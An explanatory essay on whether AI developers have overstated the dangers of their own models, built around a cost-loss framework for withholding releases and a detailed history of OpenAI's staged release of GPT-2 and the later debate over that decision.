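# When AI developers overstated the dangers of their own systems

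## What counts as overstating a danger

Since 2019, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have several times withheld their own systems, or limited who could use them, because they judged the systems dangerous. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, at first released only in part. Some of these warnings now look too strong. It is hard to tell whether they were overstated, partly because a warning can be right to give even if the harm never happens, and partly because developers can mean several different things when they call a system dangerous.

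### Models, weights and thresholds

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code, after training on enormous amounts of it. Such a model is a neural network, made of simple processing units whose connections have different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output improves. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying them costs almost nothing.

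A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets people send requests over the internet keeps control over how the model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says such a developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. Anyone with the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its refusals of harmful requests and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it again.

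A developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from withholding a model entirely to releasing it to everyone. One is staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and studies the effects between steps.

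Large developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Its judgments often refer to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model and as early as development for a Critical one. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries,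 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated policies of this kind in 2025. Most such policies began as voluntary, though OpenAI (2026) has since explained how its practices line up with a Californian law and a European code of practice. Companies also revise their policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had previously tracked, from the 2025 version of its framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported another rewrite in August. Anyone who checks an old warning against a threshold therefore needs to know which version was in force at the time.

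### Why false alarms matter

Builder optimism is the hypothesis that people who build a technology systematically underestimate its risks. Bengio and colleagues describe a pace of AI development that pushes companies to put speed before risk management, and note that developers bear only part of the potential harm. These are reasons to suspect builder optimism in AI, since people who gain from a release and would not bear most of the harm have a motive to think harm is unlikely.

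If the hypothesis of builder optimism is right, developers should typically err by giving no warning of a real danger, or too weak a one. A false alarm, which warns of a danger the system did not pose, is the opposite error, so each one from a developer seems to count against the hypothesis. It may not count for much, since the hypothesis concerns a tendency and a company can exaggerate one danger of a model while overlooking another. But any such assessment first requires establishing which warnings were false alarms.

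### Four things a developer can say or do

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that writes good computer code, and its staff begin to worry about the electronic locks on hotel doors.

The company might assert a capability, for example that a person without technical training can use Heron to open locks from the five biggest makers. Anyone with the model and five locks can test this. Opening a lock is strong evidence for the claim, but failing to open one may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly or lacked the right tools. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Still, if skilled testers with proper equipment spend months trying and open none of the locks, the claim was wrong. And if the company itself succeeded only on locks with the security features switched off, it overstated the capability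 from the start.

A forecast of harm goes further, claiming for example that if the company publishes Heron, burglars will use it and hotel thefts will rise within the year. If Heron were openly available for a year and thefts did not rise, that forecast would be wrong, even if the capability is real. Burglars may not bother with software, or they may already own a cheap gadget that does the job. In the second case Heron gives them no uplift, meaning no improvement on what they could already do. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework reflect the same distinction, with the capability in one column and the associated harm in another.

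"We cannot rule out that Heron opens hotel locks" is more about the company's evidence than about locks. Later discovering that Heron cannot open any does not make the claim false. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the company already had evidence excluding the danger, though a critic could also fairly complain if the company had skipped an easy test. The claim is therefore safe to make, and there is some reason to distrust it, because it is consistent with a chance of one in a thousand as well as a chance of one in two.

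Further testing can resolve doubt about whether a model has a dangerous capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1 it had run more tests, and it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Treating a model as past a threshold only because the developer cannot rule it out is a precautionary classification. Similarly, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

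Finally, the company may restrict the release, say by keeping Heron's weights and giving access only to lock makers. A restriction is an act, so it can't be true or false, but it can be a bad decision, either because its drawbacks outweighed the danger or because it could not have worked, for example if an equally good model was already free to download. Outsiders easily read a restriction as an assertion that Heron can open any door, when the company meant only that it could not rule out the danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers base how openly they release weights on demonstrated safety and contextual risk. Under a strict version of that policy, every "cannot rule out" would lead to a restriction, and the number of restrictions would be a poor measure of how many dangers anyone had asserted.

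### Unreasonable, or merely mistaken

Suppose testers using Heron open three of the five locks in a laboratory, and the company withholds the model with a warning. That warning is reasonable even if it later emerges that the makers had quietly fixed the flaw in every lock on the market. If the company's only evidence is that Heron can recite a lock manual, and it withholds the model with a dramatic announcement, its warning is a guess, even if a gang proves it right a year later by using Heron to rob a hotel.

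A company's warning should be judged by the evidence the company had at the time or could easily have obtained. Judging it by what happened later is easier and much more common. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, which Kat Woods posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, villagers run out when a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, see no wolf and conclude that his probabilities are wrong. This is a statistical mistake, because one outcome cannot discredit such a forecast. Roulston and Smith (2004) point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a paper on weather warnings, that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms.

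A long run of outcomes can show whether warnings were overstated, and signal detection theory and Bayesian updating offer ways to assess it. But the run has to be long. If a boy gives forty separate warnings, each with an accurate 5% chance of a wolf, he still has about one chance in eight of never seeing one. There have been far fewer than forty main AI cases since 2019, and a developer that writes "cannot rule out" has not given a percentage that anyone could check.

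### When the warning changes the outcome

A developer's warning about a model can change how the model is handled, so a lack of harm afterwards does not by itself show that the warning was overstated. When OpenAI published its doubt about Astra in August, it also announced stricter security controls, a pause in internal work that did not yet meet them, monitoring of all uses in which the model acts as an agent, and tests with government agencies. If no serious attack with Astra ever follows, the danger may never have existed, or the precautions may have worked.

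This argument could excuse any failed warning, so it needs limits. It applies only where the precautions could plausibly have stopped the harm. Precautions are also often missing somewhere, because a rival may publish a comparable model without restrictions, the developer may drop its own, or the weights may leak. Solaiman recounts how Stability AI, a British company, began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion before a planned release of the weights, which leaked 12 days later. If the feared harm does not occur where a model circulates freely, precautions elsewhere cannot explain its absence. The problem affects claims about capability less than forecasts, because testers can examine a model in a laboratory regardless of the precautions in force outside.

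### When withholding pays

Whether a restriction was reasonable before the fact depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the model does a certain harm if the developer releases it, L the size of that harm, r the share of it that withholding prevents, and C the cost of withholding. Release carries an expected loss of p × L. Withholding costs C for certain and still leaves the unprevented part of the harm, p × L × (1 − r). Withholding is therefore the cheaper choice if

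**p × L × r > C**

Forecasters have long used a simpler version, which Roulston and Smith apply to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each leave their work for an hour, at $10 each, they lose $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss, which here is 10%. If his estimates are accurate, up to 90% of his cries may be false alarms. The calculation assumes that the villagers save all the sheep whenever they come. That assumption would be far too generous for AI, and the factor r removes it.

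Suppose p = 5%, L = 100, r = 0.5 and C = 1, with L and C in the same unit. Withholding then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is more than C, so the developer should withhold. Its total expected loss falls from 5 to 3.5. Over twenty such decisions, withholding causes a loss of 20 and prevents, on average, a loss of 50. But on average nineteen of the twenty models would have done no harm anyway, and withholding them will look like a false alarm to anyone who judges by outcomes. The record may look even worse if r = 0.5 means that withholding stops the harm completely half of the time. The one dangerous model then also has an even chance of causing no harm, so on average only one decision in forty leads to visible harm.

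The answer is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. With the other values fixed, withholding is no longer worthwhile once p drops to 2% or r drops to 20%. Leaks lower r, and so do competitors, because withholding a model prevents little if others will match it next month. OpenAI's framework accounts for competitors by letting the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include saying so publicly and staying more protective than the other developer.

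C includes more than lost sales. Solaiman writes that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies and give outsiders fewer chances to study or audit a model. Precautions short of withholding a model also have drawbacks. Constantin put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which mentions holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, concedes that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases.

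The formula makes the case for withholding look weaker than it is, for two reasons. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and a developer that counts only its own share of L will withhold too seldom. It also treats the choice as final, although only publishing the weights is irreversible, and a developer that waits can still publish them the next year.

The risk of losing credibility is a reason to warn less readily. A developer can withhold a model without anyone's agreement, but its next warning will be of little use if governments and other companies have stopped listening. Roulston and Smith modeled an audience that responds less as false alarms accumulate. In their simplest version, even when responding costs almost nothing, the best policy is to warn only when the probability of harm is above about 58%, which would rule out warning of a 5% risk. But the result depends heavily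 on the setting. Where confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very impatient with false alarms, as is arguably the case with AI, raising the threshold for warnings reduces the expected cost by less than 5%, because such an audience acts only on near-certain forecasts, which are very rare.

How quickly real audiences tire of warnings is an open question. *Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research center Bushfire CRC, describes warning fatigue as something people take for granted. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, concludes that a single false alarm usually does not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, but that frequent false alarms weaken the response over time. Stating the risk as a number probably helps. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss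 Game*, cite earlier studies in which people given a quantified risk made better decisions than those given only a best guess, though still not the best decisions possible.

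## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and said in the same post that it would not release the full model. AI researchers at the time usually shared their models freely, and most press coverage was about OpenAI's refusal to do so rather than the model.

### The announcement

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly, it can continue any opening a user supplies. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported training the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI had collected from links that Reddit users rated well. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

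GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on topics that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked its published samples by hand. At its best, the model could write a coherent page or more, but a person had to discard the failed attempts.

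OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could "imagine": writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The closest it came to demonstrating any of these was a version of GPT-2, trained further on Amazon reviews, that could write a review with a chosen star rating. OpenAI gave evidence for its claim about what GPT-2 could do, but it did not estimate how likely the malicious uses were or how much harm they would do.

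OpenAI withheld the weights of the full model, the training dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss it again in six months. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model themselves, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It never claimed that it could permanently keep others from having such a model.

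### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines. The day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019) attributed it to OpenAI in the British newspaper *The Independent*, under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The phrase does not appear in the announcement or in the posts OpenAI published with the later releases.

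The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* traced the misunderstanding to an email that OpenAI had sent to selected journalists under embargo. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and the headlines merged the two. OpenAI later explained that it had meant only that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe, not that it knew the model to be dangerous, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

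Journalists who called the model "too dangerous" stated as fact a danger that OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out, but they did not invent the danger. OpenAI had written that it was holding the model back because of "concerns about malicious applications". David Luan, its vice president of engineering, told *Wired* that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate high-quality fake news, a remark repeated in an article from the World Economic Forum (2019).

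The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline overwrought, although she also found GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike. The Next Web called the model impressive but not terrifying in February, but in August, after OpenAI had published a larger version, it ran *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*. When OpenAI published the full model in November, Slashdot repeated a headline from the technology site The Verge, *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*, which again misattributed the phrase "too dangerous" to the company.

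### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time. It first listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected those counts to 124, 355 and 774 million.

OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version, about 8% of the size of the full model, with its announcement in February. It presented this version as a model for researchers to experiment with and did not mention any plan to publish the larger versions.

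In May OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version and used the term "staged release" for the first time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance, but in November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". If OpenAI had such a plan in February, it had not told the public, which partly excuses the early headlines. OpenAI argued in May that the 355-million model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full one, and that many groups could already train something as good. It also gave selected partners access to the two largest models, and published a large collection of text generated by all four sizes so that others could study how to detect it.

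OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, along with the first edition of a long report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In it, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave two main reasons for the release. They had found minimal evidence of misuse, and people were using the smaller models for good purposes, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar. OpenAI released the model even though it wrote that tests on readers had made it "generally more cautious" about publishing language models.

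In November OpenAI released the full model. Readers had found its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help people working on detection. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer prevent much misuse. OpenAI said it had continued the staged release anyway to give other developers a test case of the full process.

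### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how convincing GPT-2 was. In their first study, they gave each of the three largest models the first one or two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article and generated 20 continuations. They kept the three or four most readable from each set and asked people whether they found them credible. People found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the figure was around 75%, which was statistically similar to that for real articles from the newspaper. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of participants found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

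Keeping the best few of 20 texts makes the model look better than it is. This is a fair test of what a propagandist with an editor could do, but not of what a spammer could do with thousands of unread texts. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a program generated the texts and screened out common faults such as stray advertisements, and nobody picked the best ones. The researchers combined participants' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

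The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter model, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release it. That argument works only if it was acceptable to publish the smaller model in August. The full model's score of 6.91 is also an average, and the model's advantage lay mainly in its best texts, which are the ones a propagandist with an editor would use.

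The participants' comments were less reassuring than the scores, because people who noticed mistakes or missing sources often explained them away when the story sounded plausible. The two studies support OpenAI's claim in February that GPT-2 could produce convincing false news. They do not measure uplift, since neither tested how much time or money a propagandist would save, and readers can find a story credible without changing their minds or their votes.

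### Could extremists use it?

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a more specific misuse. They collected writings and speeches from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism) and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each collection separately, continuing its training on those texts so that it would imitate them.

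They prompted each of the four resulting models with the beginning of a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of the answer as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the pieces into one long text. Each model produced about 50 of these texts. To check whether the texts stuck to their ideology, the researchers identified the words distinctive of each model and had a program sort the texts into four groups by topic.

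The texts fell into clear clusters, and each model used the vocabulary of its sources, but the imitation was imperfect. One text from the white supremacist model argued for the destruction of Christianity for several lines before returning to the usual targets, apparently because one of the source manifestos included opposing arguments in order to rebut them.

This is good evidence that a determined group could have built a propaganda generator, but weaker evidence that one would have wanted to. The Middlebury researchers had not yet tested whether experts or ordinary readers could tell the generated texts from real ones, although they planned to. A group that already has manifestos may also not need more text. The researchers answered that extremists often try to swamp the conversation under a popular video or post, where quantity matters more than quality.

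### Could software detect it?

If platforms could reliably recognize machine-written text, GPT-2 would be much less useful to a propagandist. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI built the detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it, and tested it on 5,000 web documents and 5,000 GPT-2 passages.

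A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose that 1 in 100 posts on a platform is machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts. Of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be false. With 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven flags would be correct. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

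The test conditions were also favorable. The passages were several hundred words long, and accuracy fell below 90% for texts shorter than about 70 words, which includes many social media posts. Fine-tuning also makes detection harder. A simpler detector from OpenAI dropped to 76% accuracy when someone fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without retraining the detector. The Middlebury researchers tested a detector from the developers of Grover, a rival text generator, and in a small sample it missed most of the propaganda from fine-tuned models. But it hardly ever mistook human writing for machine writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be reason to suspect a network of accounts.

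Solaiman and colleagues were more reassured by the methods platforms already used to catch coordinated campaigns. Large platforms look partly at how fast an account posts, how many accounts share an IP address and who is connected to whom. Better prose does little to help a campaign that these signals expose.

### Who might have misused it?

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three levels of skill. The least skilled were amateurs motivated by ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle had moderate programming skills and could build a tool for posting spam, for example. The most skilled were advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments.

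OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans to do so, but no cases of misuse and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The people who discussed misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May.

OpenAI attributed the talk of misusing GPT-2 to the media attention that followed its own announcement. If that is right, the warning drew would-be misusers' attention to the model, though apparently none of them were able to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought", which was the closest OpenAI came in 2019 to admitting that it had overestimated a danger.

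The lack of observed misuse is limited evidence that the full model was safe. Monitoring public forums can reveal what amateurs are doing, but a government agency is unlikely to discuss its plans there. OpenAI acknowledged this and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The period was also short. Until August, anyone without a partnership agreement could use only the two smallest models, so one would expect no harm in the first six months whether or not the full model was dangerous.

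Yochai Benkler of Harvard, quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's page for *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019), thought that generating text at scale was unlikely to affect most forms of disinformation. He argued that political extremists and trolls write the most damaging false stories, which tend to exploit deep-seated hatred over subjects such as immigration. If he was right, a shortage of text was not holding propagandists back, and GPT-2 gave most of them little help even if every claim about its capability was true.

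### The replications

The case for withholding GPT-2 depended on how soon someone else would build it. Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of fast.ai, which had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated what that would take in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a day after the announcement. OpenAI had trained the first GPT on eight graphics processors in a month, so he guessed that a model ten times the size would need eighty. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for around $20,000. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

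In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own version of GPT-2, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The chip company Nvidia had meanwhile trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

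In the formula from the previous section, replication lowers r, the share of the harm that withholding prevents. Until August, r may have been substantial for people who could neither train a model nor get one elsewhere. After Gokaslan and Cohen published their replication that month, r was close to zero for anyone who could use a downloaded model. OpenAI still withheld the full GPT-2 until November, and this later part of the delay is much harder to defend as a precaution than the earlier part.

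The earlier part of the withholding did roughly what OpenAI had promised, giving it the time it wanted, about six months, before a comparable model became public. Several other developers helped by following OpenAI's example for a while, though in February an observer might reasonably have expected competitors to make withholding pointless within weeks. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models, and Leahy kept his copy private.

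But the delay affected the wrong people. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills, and OpenAI's monitoring had found no serious attempts at misuse by these groups. The groups most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2 could build their own model. Howard had made the same point in February, arguing that the greatest threat was a foreign power with $100,000 to spend on an election.

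### The argument over the decision

Howard described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to generate hype. Other critics worried about what secrecy would do to open research.

GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of GPT, without any major new idea in its design. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, mocked the worry about misuse in a post that he marked as a joke. He wrote that every new human can also be used to spread fake news and conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should therefore stop having babies. The joke makes a serious point about uplift, because many people could already write such material without GPT-2.

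Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to this kind of criticism in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a response to an open letter that had urged OpenAI to release the model. Both appeared in the online magazine The Gradient. Zelikman pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model must guess the next word of a passage from its broader context. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on the test, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, from 99 to 8.6. Humans score about 1 or 2. OpenAI also reported a less dramatic result, that the share of words guessed correctly rose only from 59% to 63%, compared with over 95% for humans.

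Howard replied that the critics were judging the novelty of the design, which matters to academics, when a tool's effect on society depends on what it can do. He added that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He seems right that capability is what matters here, because how new a model's design is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. But his reply doesn't refute LeCun's point, since people can be stunned by a machine that writes even if it adds little to what human writers already do.

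Zelikman had a better answer to that. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. When the US Federal Communications Commission was considering ending its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with fake comments in favor of ending them, which were recognizable because their wording was almost identical. People can write varied comments, but that is slow and expensive. GPT-2, he argued, could produce any number of short, varied and realistic ones for almost nothing. The uplift is much more plausible here than with long news articles, because a short comment leaves the model little room to contradict itself.

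One criticism was that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that OpenAI had shown journalists the large model before any researcher he knew of had seen it, and concluded that "they intentionally blew it up". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, was milder. His institute had adopted a staged release for Grover. He applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* reported an overblown media reaction and complaints about OpenAI's self-promotion.

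OpenAI clearly wanted attention, but it could also have believed its own warning. It organized the press coverage in advance and ended its announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs. Embargoes are routine, though, and a company interested only in hype would have had little reason to write that it wasn't sure of its decision or that others could copy the model. These admissions are weak evidence of sincerity, since OpenAI lost nothing by making them and they didn't appear in the headlines. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press "whether intentional or not", which may be as much as anyone can establish from the outside.

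Unlike most defenders of OpenAI's decision, Zelikman counted the publicity as a benefit. He thought that new laws would need public attention, and that flatly refusing to release a model would attract more of it than promising to wait for better rules. This argument was unlikely to reassure people who suspected a publicity stunt.

Cohen, one of the two people who replicated GPT-2 at Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for identifying their own output. OpenAI's results partly contradict him. RoBERTa, which has a different design, detected GPT-2's text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equivalent capacity did, and researchers without the weights could still train a detector on the samples OpenAI had published in May. But they could not fine-tune the full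 model and test their detectors on its output, and detectors did worst on text from fine-tuned models.

Howard thought the loss went beyond detection. Small organizations without $100,000 could not use the technology at full scale, and people who can't try a tool have trouble understanding its limits. He expected defenses to be stronger if many of the people affected could work on them. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2, although he believed OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

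Still, when asked whether OpenAI should release the model, Howard wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." His title refers to zero-day attacks, in which someone exploits a software flaw before the defenders know about it. In computer security, people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt a looser norm. He was sure people would use GPT-2 maliciously. He thought releasing it would make that happen sooner, but withholding it would leave the victims with fewer defenses and less understanding.

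Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report, recalled in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

The defense that depends least on GPT-2 itself is that developers needed practice. Zelikman called the case "a good toy example" and argued that the field should work out its rules on models with limited consequences before it had to apply them to dangerous ones. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them because none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later models.

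This argument justifies more caution than the danger of GPT-2 alone would, since a rehearsal is worthwhile even if the model turns out to be harmless. It would have been more convincing if the public had known it was watching a rehearsal. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, but it gave the danger of misuse as the reason. Most people saw only the headlines, so for them the precedent was a company calling its text generator too dangerous to release and then releasing it nine months later.

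## How the judgment on GPT-2 changed, 2019 to 2026

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and considered amateurs a less immediate threat than it had at first. It did not call its original worry a mistake, and it expected misuse to increase as generated text became more reliable and coherent. Solaiman and colleagues thought someone would eventually build an easy-to-use public tool for producing text in bulk, which they called a substantial threat, but they could not predict when. OpenAI was later more critical of its decision to withhold the model.

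### Outsized caution, then a misplaced worry

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* traced the decision to an outdated view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment by treating existing systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

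OpenAI now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, and developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. If that is right, releasing a model usually helps safety, and a developer that withholds one learns less.

The first wording seems to have been harsher. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". The second change corrects an error, since OpenAI did release the model.

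OpenAI's chief executive went further in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalled that the company had been nervous about publishing GPT-2's weights because it wasn't sure what they would do to society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry," he wrote, but he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

Altman's stated reason was uncertainty about the effects. This is much closer to what OpenAI told the public in 2019 than the explanation about a sudden AGI, which he did not repeat. Being unsure about a model's effects is not an error just because the effects turn out to be mild. In the same post, Altman promised to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence comes in, which is a fair description of how OpenAI handled GPT-2.

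Both statements also suit OpenAI's business, because it sells access to its models and benefits if people believe that releasing them makes AI safer. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the 2026 post as partly a justification of OpenAI's business decisions. This business interest is a reason to check the history given in the statements, but it doesn't make that history false.

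### Brundage's reply

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company, responded to the March 2025 post within days. He praised most of it but thought it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI published the model incrementally and shared what it had learned at each step. He said that no part of this had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

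He also asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate given what OpenAI knew in 2019. TechCrunch quoted this part of his reply in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He conceded that releasing GPT-2 at once would probably have been fine, but denied that this made it responsible to do so with the information available at the time.

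Brundage's last objection, about future models, was that the passage set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and without that evidence a company would just keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking why the post took this form and what the company hoped to achieve by dismissing caution in such a lopsided way.

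This objection is only partly fair to the post. OpenAI also wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it wanted to develop safeguards even against risks that were not yet causing harm. A company that demanded overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would not write that. But in the passage on GPT-2, OpenAI does use a harmless outcome to make past caution look excessive, and Brundage had some reason to worry about where that would lead. In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, though these were among the main dangers for which it had held back GPT-2.

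Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative questioned iterative deployment itself. He told Nolan that it works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's new systems would differ so little from the old ones. If a new model is very different from the last, experience with the old one may not help much.

### What OpenAI wrote in 2019

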